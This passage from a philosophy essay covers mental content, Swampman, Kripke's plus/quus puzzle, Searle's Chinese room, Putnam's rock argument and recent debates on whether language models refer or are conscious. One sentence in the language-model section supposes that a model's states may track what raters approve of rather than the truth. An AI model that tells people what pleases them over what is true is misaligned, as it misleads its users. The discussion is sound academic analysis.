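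This seems plausible, but it does not yet explain Plantinga's example of a belief about a writer's subtlety. Cells can't detect subtlety as they detect a shape or a movement, and nobody's ancestors survived by recognising it. People also have beliefs about Sherlock Holmes, next year's harvest and prime numbers, none of which can have caused anything in their brains. The theories explain best how an animal can be right or wrong about what is in front of it.

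### Indication and belief

Plantinga accepts that brains contain detectors. He says that we can speak of their "content" if we like, but that this kind of content has nothing to do with belief. A thermostat doesn't believe that the room is cold. When someone's blood is short of salt, a structure in the body registers this, but neither the person nor the structure believes anything about salt.

Materialists can agree that indication is not belief. Dretske, Fodor, Millikan and Neander added something to indication or replaced it because indication, unlike belief, can't be false. *Against Materialism* doesn't discuss what they added, and Plantinga refers readers to an appendix elsewhere for his criticisms of attempts to turn indicators into beliefs. He could say that an indicator with an evolutionary history is still only an indicator. That seems fair for the frog's signal, which hardly anyone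 would call a belief. As a general objection, it repeats the intuition behind step 4.

Horowitz (2011), in *Plantinga on Materialism and Intentionality*, argues that we have no reason to think that interactions among physical things can't determine content. He adds that aboutness is neutral between materialism and dualism, and that this is why Plantinga's argument failed. He seems to be right that Plantinga hasn't shown that such interactions can't determine content. But this gives us little reason to think that they do, and for that a materialist needs one of the theories of content to work.

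The philosopher Michael Tooley debated Plantinga in the 2008 book *Knowledge of God*, and reviews by Church (2013) and Rowe (2008) describe the exchange. Tooley replied that material things can have beliefs if causal relations fix what the beliefs are about. Plantinga objected that Tooley "merely assumes" that they do. Tooley's account of belief also relied on experiences, and Plantinga complained that Tooley had simply assumed a material object could have any. Rowe agreed that Tooley was not entitled to this assumption. Plantinga added that even if a material object could have experiences, a mere sequence of qualia is not a belief. Tooley's account is vulnerable because it explains aboutness partly through feeling, which materialists find even harder to explain. Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's accounts of content don't rely on feeling.

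### Swampman

If content depends on history, a perfect physical copy of a thinker might not think. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy.

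Most people feel that Swampman has beliefs. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adapts Shylock's speech to express this intuition, asking whether Swampman wouldn't laugh if tickled. But natural selection never favoured any of Swampman's parts, so on Millikan's account his brain states have no functions and are not about anything. Dretske's account has a similar problem, at least until Swampman has learned something. Fodor's theory has less trouble with Swampman because the dependence between causal links is a matter of what would cause what, and Swampman is just like Davidson in this respect.

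Millikan, Neander and Papineau accept that Swampman has no beliefs. They can say that they are describing what beliefs are in the actual world, as chemists discovered what water is. Swampman's states might closely resemble beliefs without being beliefs, just as XYZ resembles water without being water. Davidson himself said that Swampman had no thoughts, because he could not recognise friends he had never met. This reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept than the claim that XYZ isn't water, because Swampman would presumably protest if told that he had never had a thought.

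Swampman also makes it hard to see how mental content affects behaviour. He behaves exactly like Davidson, for the same physical reasons, so if he has no beliefs, having beliefs seems to make no difference to what anyone does. Plantinga made a related argument against materialism in 2012. As the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2012) summarises it, beliefs and intentions would not cause actions in the usual way if materialism were true. Tooley replied that Plantinga had failed to distinguish explaining a physical movement from explaining an intentional action. In *Functionalism and Materialism*, Plantinga (2012) answered that this reply depends on functionalism, which he rejects.

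Dretske designed his theory partly to deal with this problem. The electrical properties of the jay's brain state are enough to explain how it makes the jay turn away on a particular afternoon. But to explain why this state controls turning away at all, we have to mention that it indicated monarchs when the jay was learning. If Dretske is right, content makes a causal difference in a wholly physical world, though it does so when learning rewires the jay's brain, not each time the jay turns away.

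### Plus and quus

Kripke published a puzzle in 1982 that troubles any theory on which what people mean depends on how they are disposed to respond. Suppose that someone has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Now we ask her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that when she used the word "plus" in the past, she meant a different function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
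- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus before, she should answer 5 now to stay consistent. Nobody believes she meant quus, but every sum she has ever done fits both functions. So what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus?

She was surely disposed to say 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke replies that her dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, this view implies that she is correctly calculating some other function rather than adding badly. This is the disjunction problem applied to arithmetic. Defining what she means as the function she would calculate if she made no mistakes is circular, because a mistake is an answer that doesn't fit what she meant. Kripke's most general objection is that what she means determines what she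 *should* answer, whereas her dispositions determine only what she *would* answer.

Fodor could reply that her wrong answers depend on her right ones, as the link with shrews depends on the link with mice. It is less clear how his theory could apply to numbers, which don't cause anything.

Millikan answered Kripke with an example about hoverflies. When a male hoverfly sees something that could be a female, he turns onto a course that will intercept it if it has a female's usual size and speed. One could invent a quus-like rule that matches his behaviour except at some angle that no male has ever encountered. But the ordinary rule explains how his ancestors caught their mates, and the exception adds nothing to that explanation. So following the ordinary rule is his biological purpose, even at angles no hoverfly has tried and even if he usually misses. Millikan thinks human meanings rest on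 purposes of the same general kind, though people acquire them through learning.

This is an improvement, because the question becomes which rule *explains* past successes, not merely which rule fits them. It also supplies a sense of "should", as in "a heart should pump". But it's doubtful that this is the sense that applies to beliefs. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave offspring, and false beliefs might sometimes do that. If sick people who overrate their chances recover more often, a mechanism that makes them too optimistic may be working as it should, even though their belief is false.

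*The Other Explanatory Gap* builds a version of Levine's argument on this kind of difference. It takes from Davidson the idea that we understand people by finding their beliefs and desires mostly reasonable in light of one another, whereas we understand physical systems by finding laws. It argues that even if laws linked brain states with beliefs, we would not understand why those laws held. The paper suggests that philosophers have neglected this gap because it is easier to imagine a zombie that feels nothing than one that has all the usual causes and effects but believes nothing. On Millikan's theory, Swampman is close to being the second kind of zombie.

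Kripke's puzzle doesn't help dualists, however. He considers the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind, unlike any disposition or feeling, but finds it mysterious how any state of a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many sums. The same question arises for a soul with basic thoughts as for a brain, which supports Horowitz's claim that aboutness is neutral between materialism and dualism.

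### Is content only a gloss?

In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan argues that we should stop looking for a natural relation that ties each brain state to its content. On her account, scientists who study a mechanism in the brain describe the mathematical function it computes. For example, a mechanism in early vision may take in a pattern of light intensities and calculate where they change most sharply. These places usually mark the edges of objects in our surroundings, so scientists describe the mechanism as representing edges. Egan calls this description in terms of edges a gloss. It helps people see how the calculation contributes to sight, and different purposes might call for a different gloss.

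Egan's proposal would explain why nobody can agree on what the frog's brain state represents. "Fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" are all glosses, and we can choose whichever suits what we want to explain. But the scientists who choose a gloss have thoughts about frogs and edges. If those thoughts also have content only under somebody's gloss, then all content is derived, and there is no original content for it to derive from. The proposal seems convincing for the early stages of vision but much less so for the beliefs of the people studying them, and Plantinga was asking about beliefs.

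### Does aboutness depend on experience?

Some philosophers think that explanations of content through causes and functions have left out consciousness. According to Mendelovici and Bourget's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2022), philosophers have widely assumed in recent decades that feeling and aboutness are independent, but several have now challenged this. Terry Horgan and John Tienson hold that some states are about things because of what it is like to be in them, a view known as phenomenal intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* describes their 2002 paper as seminal.

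Suppose a picture on the wall looks crooked to someone. She already knows that her experience is accurate if the picture is crooked. She doesn't first have to find out what usually causes such experiences, or what her visual system evolved to do. If a scientist kept a brain alive in a vat and gave it an experience that felt the same, the brain too would seem to see a crooked picture, and it would be wrong.

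If Swampman has experiences, then on this view he can have thoughts right away. The view might also settle what a thought is about where causes don't. Woodward argues that theories based on functional roles fail to give thoughts determinate contents, and that adding causal links to the outside world creates a new problem, because those links don't match the contents that states actually have. When a ripe tomato looks red, for instance, the brain is responding to a complicated way of reflecting light, but the tomato seems to have a simple, uniform colour. According to Woodward, these theories fail because causal relations alone can't make anything be about anything.

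That is very close to Plantinga's step 4 and open to the same objection, that it reports an intuition. But it need not lead to dualism. Bourget (2019), in *Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality*, names Loar as one of the most influential critics of attempts to explain content through causes and functional roles alone. Loar thought we can't fully understand aboutness without the first-person perspective, but he was a materialist, the one who explained the gap between pain and C-fibres by phenomenal concepts.

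On the strongest version of the view, all aboutness is phenomenal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, relatively few philosophers accept this, among them Mendelovici, Farkas and David Pitt. The difficulty is that someone fast asleep still believes that Paris is crowded in August, although the belief doesn't feel like anything at the time. Defenders may say that the belief is about Paris only because it would lead to a conscious thought about Paris if the person woke and considered the question, or they may deny that such beliefs are strictly about anything.

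They also need conscious thoughts to differ in how they feel, and some do seem to. "The old man the boats" sounds like nonsense until the reader notices that "man" is the verb, and then the same words feel different. Sceptics attribute this difference to a feeling of understanding, or to mental images of old people crewing boats. It is harder to believe that thinking that 79 is prime feels different from thinking that 83 is prime, apart from the sound of the words in one's head.

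If the strongest version is right, the two problems materialists started with are one problem. A zombie would have no beliefs, even when it said it was conscious. Theories about frogs would explain how animals keep track of flies, but not how anything comes to have original content. Materialists would have to explain experience before they could explain belief, and doing so would get them most of the way.

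Dretske also wanted to merge the problems, but in the other direction. In a 1995 book he argued that how an experience feels is a matter of what it represents, so a physical theory of representation would explain both. His view implies that Swampman would feel nothing if he put his hand on a hot stove. Dretske accepted this, but most people find it much harder to believe than the claim that Swampman has no beliefs. Chalmers's complaint that "represent" has two senses, only one of which involves experience, applies here too.

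Even if experience gives thoughts some of their content, it probably can't give them all of it. If a woman in Paris had an exact double on a distant planet, living in an exact copy of the city, everything would feel the same to both women. But when each thought about how crowded her city was, only one of them would be thinking about Paris. The obvious explanation is that only one of them has had any contact with Paris. So a materialist who had explained how experiences arise would still need a theory like Dretske's or Fodor's to explain why the woman's thought is about Paris and not its copy.

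## Can computation supply meaning or experience?

Materialists have often looked to computers to explain how a physical state can be about something, such as Paris. A computer stores addresses, answers questions and corrects spelling, and we can explain how it does so without supposing that it has a soul. If thinking is a kind of computing, any physical system that ran the right program would have a mind.

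The idea that computation can supply meaning or experience combines two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. The first is that there is a fact about which computations a physical system carries out. The second is that carrying out the right computation is enough for meaning or experience. A laptop might really run a chess program, for instance, without meaning or feeling anything.

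### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could also answer such questions because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories, a view Searle called "strong AI".

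Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good that his answers match those of a native speaker. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones.

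In his Chinese room thought experiment, John Searle imagines himself doing everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese. He concludes that if he doesn't understand Chinese by running the program, neither does the computer. A program specifies what to do with symbols based on their form, or syntax, and Searle thinks syntax alone can never produce meaning. He argues that any meaning in a computer's symbols comes from the people who program and use it.

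Many of Searle's critics gave what he calls the systems reply. They agreed that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but said that he is only part of a larger system that includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle says, it can't understand Chinese either.

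That last step doesn't follow, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A man can't fit into a shoebox, but his foot can. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a 1980 note, makes a similar point with Stevenson's story. If Mr Hyde runs a process called Dr Jekyll in his head, Jekyll might understand Chinese even though Hyde doesn't, provided Jekyll meets the other conditions for understanding.

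Searle's better response was to ask why anyone should believe in this second understander. The only evidence for it is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the question at issue. He added that a stomach also has inputs, outputs and a process in between that someone could describe as a program, yet nobody thinks stomachs understand anything. His critics complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had misunderstood the systems reply, as his mocking remark about "bits of paper" showed. They had a point, because rules good enough to match a native speaker on any story would be enormously complicated, and a man might need centuries to produce one answer by hand. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such a process could do.

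The Chinese room argument seems to show that good answers don't prove understanding, and that the man lacks it. It doesn't show that nothing in the room understands. But defenders of the systems reply still need to explain what makes the system's symbols about hamburgers.

### Robots, water pipes and rainstorms

One such account, from researchers at Yale, puts the computer in a robot with a television camera and motors, so that it can see and handle things in the outside world. Searle replies that the researchers have now admitted that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

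This answer is weaker than it looks, because on theories like Dretske's or Fodor's, a symbol can be about something even if whatever handles the symbol doesn't know what. A frog's brain can represent flies, for example, though none of its cells knows anything about them. The robot's symbol for hamburgers might therefore be about hamburgers even if the man inside doesn't know it. However, Searle is right that his opponents have conceded something. On these theories, a symbol's content comes from its links with the world or from its history, so two robots could run the same program with symbols that were about different things. Many materialists can accept the narrow conclusion that a program *by itself* doesn't supply meaning.

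Other critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves until the right answer comes out. He thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that such a simulation copies the pattern of the firing but not the brain's power to produce thought. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips will probably say that the pipes, like the China brain, could have experiences.

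Searle held that brains are machines, and that Martians with a different chemistry might also have thoughts, just as something other than chlorophyll might be able to carry out photosynthesis. But he thought that any thinking machine would have to match the relevant causal powers of the brain. No program could guarantee this, in his view, because a simulation need not have the effects of what it simulates, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

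Searle compares a computer that simulates understanding to one that simulates a storm. A simulated storm is not a storm, but a simulated calculator really does add, so the comparison holds only if understanding is more like a storm than like addition. Functionalists think understanding is like addition, so that simulating it well enough is doing it. Searle says the brain has an extra power that produces thought, but he never says what else that power consists in, so he gives no independent reason to think understanding is more like a storm.

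### Is the wall running WordStar?

About ten years later, Searle decided that he had conceded too much. In the Chinese room argument, he had assumed that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that this gives the symbols meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that physics doesn't even determine whether something is manipulating symbols.

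Computers use voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. Cogs or water pipes would work as well, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn even suggested trained pigeons. Functionalists usually compare this with the way a carburettor can be brass or steel. Searle thinks the comparison fails because a carburettor has to have a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. A computer only needs states to which someone can assign symbols, and he thinks anything has those. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. On his account, a big enough wall is running every program, including any that a brain runs.

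He compares computers with chairs. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it would be a chair only if somebody used it as one. He holds that the same is true of computation. If so, "Is the brain a computer?" is unlike "Is the heart a pump?", which has an answer whatever anyone thinks. He also says that no reader of the study of the frog's eye by Lettvin and his colleagues complains that they failed to find out which program the frog was running.

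### A rock as a flasher and a fuse

The claim about the wall resembles a result Putnam had published in 1988. As Shagrir explains, Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical system that meets some minimal conditions implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

A small case shows how this works. Imagine two machines, each of which can be On or Off:

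- A flasher goes from On to Off, and from Off to On.
- A fuse goes from On to Off, and then stays Off.

A rock on a windowsill is always gaining or losing a little heat, and its atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so its total physical state differs from one minute to the next. Call its states in four successive minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. The rock counts as a flasher if "On" means *r1 or r3* and "Off" means *r2 or r4*. It counts as a fuse if "On" means *r1* and "Off" means *r2, r3 or r4*.

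| Time | State of the rock | Read as a flasher | Read as a fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | On | On |
| 12:01 | r2 | Off | Off |
| 12:02 | r3 | On | Off |
| 12:03 | r4 | Off | Off |

Each reading follows the rules of its machine at every step. The same method works for machines with more than two states. With enough time, someone could write down the states a computer passes through while it answers a question in Chinese, and label the rock's states to match.

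This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for a mind, because the rock would then have every mind that any program could produce. The computer scientist Mark Bishop calls this result "Dancing with Pixies" and treats it as a refutation of the view. Putnam had done as much as anyone to establish functionalism, but he publicly rejected it in the same book in which he published the result.

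### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a proper account of implementation. The labels in the table cover only what the rock actually did, while a flasher's rules also cover what it *would* do in other circumstances. If a bird had landed on the rock at 12:01 and warmed it slightly, the rock would have been in a different state, labeled neither On nor Off. Nothing about the rock would have brought it back to On a minute later, whereas a real flasher would have kept flashing.

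A rock with a clock inside it might still count as a very simple machine. But a program that could plausibly matter to the mind responds to many possible inputs, and its states are made up of many smaller states that influence one another. To implement it, a system must have separate parts that correspond to those smaller states and would influence one another in the same way. Chalmers calls this "a very strong constraint", and rocks and walls don't meet it.

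Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, starts from a weaker result than Putnam's and tries to show that it is just as serious a problem for computational accounts of experience. Over a limited period, he says, any open physical system passes through the same sequence of states as a machine running a particular program. This matters if experience depends only on what actually happens. If someone removed from a conscious machine every circuit it was not going to use in the next minute, its actual states during that minute would stay the same, but it would no longer be true that it would have responded properly to other inputs. Could its experience fade as a result?

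This is a real difficulty for the view that computing is enough for experience, but much less of one for the claim that laptops compute and rocks don't. A calculator that shows 5 whatever anyone types is not adding, even when someone happens to type 2 + 3.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini rules out rocks as computers in another way. As Ma and Kanai (2026) describe his account in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a computer is a mechanism that manipulates things like voltages or beads according to rules that depend only on the differences between them, not on what they are made of. No part of a rock has this function. The stomach, Searle's example, doesn't qualify either, because digestion depends on the chemistry of acids and food. Voltages count as the same digit if the mechanism treats them the same way, whatever people call them, as when any voltage above a certain level opens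 the next gate.

Some freedom remains in choosing which function a system computes. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) show this in *From Maps to Metabolism* with an example from earlier work. A component with two inputs outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", it computes *and*, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same component computes *or*, because the output is true when at least one input is. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer interpretations fit as a system gets more complicated, but they say that the function it computes always depends partly on someone's choice.

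Piccinini can reply that both readings describe one physical pattern, in which the output is high only when both inputs are, and that this pattern is the computation. I think this reply is right about the component, but it doesn't answer Shagrir's separate point that one system can implement several complex automata at the same time. That is not a problem if implementing an automaton is only a fact about a mechanism, but it is awkward if each automaton has its own mind.

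Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that the wall is running WordStar, but that this would not help, because a physical state would still be a computational state only relative to someone's interpretation. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, however, he allowed that people might give a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers. Chalmers's and Piccinini's accounts look like good attempts to do so.

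### Who reads the voltages?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, revives the argument from interpretation and applies it to AI. He imagines a device that steps through a sequence of stable voltages. An interpreter can read the sequence as a melody using one key, and as the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices using others. The laws of physics fix the voltages, but they don't favour any of these readings.

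Lerchner admits that physics does some of the sorting, since a transistor settles at 5 volts on its own. But a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is also a real physical event, and an engineer who counts both voltages as the same symbol has chosen to ignore the difference. Lerchner calls whoever makes such choices the "mapmaker".

Lerchner then argues that a mapmaker, the agent who assigns symbols to concepts, must already have concepts. He thinks an agent gets the concept of red by picking out what many experiences of red have in common. So experience comes before concepts, and concepts come before computation. On this view, no program, however large, can produce experience, because someone must have experience before there can be a program. Giving the program a robot body doesn't help, because an engineer chose how the camera's voltages are converted into numbers. Lerchner presents this argument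 as a way to settle whether AI could be conscious without first finding a complete theory of consciousness.

The argument has several weak points. Even if only a conscious being can *describe* a process as a computation, it doesn't follow that the process needs a conscious being to occur. People decided how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, but the ground was already that high. The account of concepts is also disputed. Dretske explains how a blue jay learned to recognise monarch butterflies without referring to what the jay felt.

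Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. That is true, but a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. If pain in a brain is nevertheless a cause, because it is identical to some physical process there, then someone could say the same about a process in a chip. Lerchner thinks the brain has the right kind of physical process and the chip doesn't, and he may be right, but his argument about gates doesn't show it.

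Lerchner's answer to the fading qualia argument has the same gap. He says a chip that copies a neuron's firing leaves out its metabolism, so replacing neurons with chips removes what experience depends on. But he doesn't answer Chalmers's question about what it would be like for the person halfway through the replacement, who still behaves normally.

### Relabelling a machine and disturbing it

Ma and Kanai replied to this family of arguments in June 2026. They distinguish interpretation, which is how an observer labels a system, from implementation, which is how the system's parts affect one another. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate and so changes what the circuit stores does not depend on the label.

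Renaming every voltage in Lerchner's device would not change how it runs, but altering one of the voltages might change what happens next, whatever we call it. His melody is a single recorded sequence, and Ma and Kanai agree that nothing in such a sequence favours one reading. But a working computer also has a structure that determines which other sequences it would have gone through if its voltages had been different.

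They illustrate this with a Hopfield network, a set of connected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. If someone flips a unit, the network may correct the error and return to the same pattern. A bigger disturbance may send it to a different one. A table listing the network's outputs could match its normal behaviour perfectly, but it lacks these tendencies, so a disturbance would reveal the difference.

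The main difficulty for Ma and Kanai is that scientists have to decide where a system begins and ends, and whether to describe a brain in terms of, for example, firing rates or the voltages across cell membranes. Lerchner could say that this is mapmaking again. Ma and Kanai answer that a scientist who chooses badly will predict effects that don't occur when someone stimulates the brain, whereas calling a voltage "0" instead of "1" makes no prediction that could fail. This seems right, and it shows that choosing a description doesn't create the thing described. But they admit that the level of detail that matters to consciousness depends partly on which theory of consciousness is true.

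So there seem to be facts about what a physical system computes, in the sense that matters to Chalmers and Piccinini, but this is a modest result. Ma and Kanai explicitly set the explanatory gap aside, and their Hopfield network has the kind of organisation they require but is not a serious candidate for consciousness. Even if someone discovered the exact computation a brain carries out when a person is in pain, Levine could still ask why carrying it out feels painful.

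### Do language models refer to anything?

Computation might help to explain meaning even if it doesn't explain feeling. Language models are the obvious test. They learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and they represent words internally as long lists of numbers called vectors. When a model prints that Paris is crowded in August, readers take the sentence to be about Paris. Searle would say that its meaning comes entirely from the readers and from the people who wrote the training text. A model that has only received words can look like a man trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written in Chinese.

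Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They separate several meanings of "grounded" as applied to a model's vectors, such as having senses and a body, or having internal states that refer to things in the world. They think that reference is what matters for original content, and that a model can have it without a camera or a body. They draw on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, on which a state is about what it has the function of tracking. After initial training, developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. If raters mark down false answers about which country a city is in, this training favours internal states that track where cities really are. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that initial training on text may sometimes have a similar effect in limited domains.

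Nobody decides what any particular vector in a language model is for. Training gives the vector its job, much as getting sick gave the blue jay's brain state its job. So although one might object that the vector's content is still derived, like that of Dretske's fuel gauge, the comparison with the jay seems closer.

A more serious worry is that the raters reward whatever they believe, which is usually but not always the truth. Perhaps the model's state has the function of tracking what raters will approve of rather than where cities are. The frog and the fly raise the same problem, and someone who thinks that the frog's signal has no determinate content will probably think the same about the model's vectors. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality will say that the vectors have no original content at all unless the model has experiences.

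Lerchner accepts that a robot with sensors can connect its symbols with things in the world, and denies only that this gives the symbols a meaning that the robot experiences. Ma and Kanai note that it remains open whether, and in what sense, vectors are grounded. But if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's states refer to Paris because of how the model came to have them. Two systems could then carry out the same computation and refer to different things if they had different histories. So computation might explain how a system uses its content, but it doesn't seem to be the source of that content.

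### Does it help to be alive?

If computation doesn't explain experience, perhaps the physical properties of brains do. Searle's version of this idea, biological naturalism, has become more popular recently. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on the processes by which living things keep themselves alive. He also criticised the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had talked at length with the AI model Claude and concluded in May 2026 that it was conscious. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Seth objected that Dawkins had confused consciousness with intelligence.

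Bishop and Nasuto themselves defend a strong version of the biological view. They hold that consciousness depends on metabolism, specifically on a kind of organisation they call closure. A living cell continually makes and repairs the molecules that do the making and repairing, whereas a robot's parts come from a factory and somebody else replaces them. They argue that closure gives an animal a stake in what happens that no robot has. Hunger matters to a mouse because without food it will die. They use the term "zombie mouse" for a machine that behaves just like a mouse but has nothing at stake.

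Bishop and Nasuto think living tissue alone is not enough for understanding. Nasuto and his colleagues grew a network of rat neurons on electrodes and connected it to a small wheeled robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto say the combined system showed no sign of understanding or of acting on its own behalf, because the neurons lacked the body that gives neural activity its purpose. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since a small patch of neurons might show no sign of understanding for many other reasons.

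Bishop and Nasuto think that views like Ma and Kanai's still rely on abstraction, because "the right causal organisation" describes a type of system, and somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. But metabolism is also a type, one that includes both bacteria and whales, so if consciousness can't depend on an abstract type, it can't depend on metabolism either. Their better argument is that two systems might share a pattern of causes and effects but differ in whether anything is at stake for them.

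This idea is more promising for meaning than for feeling. One difficulty for theories of content was explaining how a physical state could be right or wrong without somebody to judge it. A living thing supplies a standard, because some of its states help keep it alive and others don't, whatever anyone thinks about them. Unlike Millikan's theory, this one doesn't depend on ancestors, so even Swampman would have something at stake as soon as he existed. But the idea is still far from explaining how a living thing could have a belief about Marcel Proust.

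Metabolism explains feeling no better than computation does. Bishop and Nasuto expect critics to say that they have assumed that life has the properties they wanted to explain. They answer that closure is a physical property that scientists can investigate. That shows that closure is real, but not that it feels like anything. A description of a cell repairing itself covers what its parts do and how they are arranged, which is all that Chalmers thinks any physical description provides. By definition, zombies metabolise but feel nothing. When Bishop and Nasuto say that hunger matters to the mouse, they may mean that the mouse needs food, which biology explains well, or that it minds being hungry, which is what we wanted to explain.

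Defenders of the biological view could say that experience just is a certain kind of living process, so it is a mistake to ask why that process comes with experience. Functionalists can say the same about a computation, and identity theorists about the firing of neurons. The biological view therefore doesn't make experience more intelligible, though it could still be right about which systems have it. Metabolism is probably not sufficient for experience, since yeast and patients under general anaesthetic metabolise but presumably have no experience.

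Computation might still be necessary for consciousness. Every creature that people are confident is conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system that processes information, so these cases don't clearly favour the biological view. Bishop and Nasuto cite a related point by Ganesh, a critic of functionalism, who notes that the right computation and the right physical conditions occur together in every observed case. To separate them, researchers would need a system that had one without the other, and a way to find out whether it felt anything without relying on what it said.
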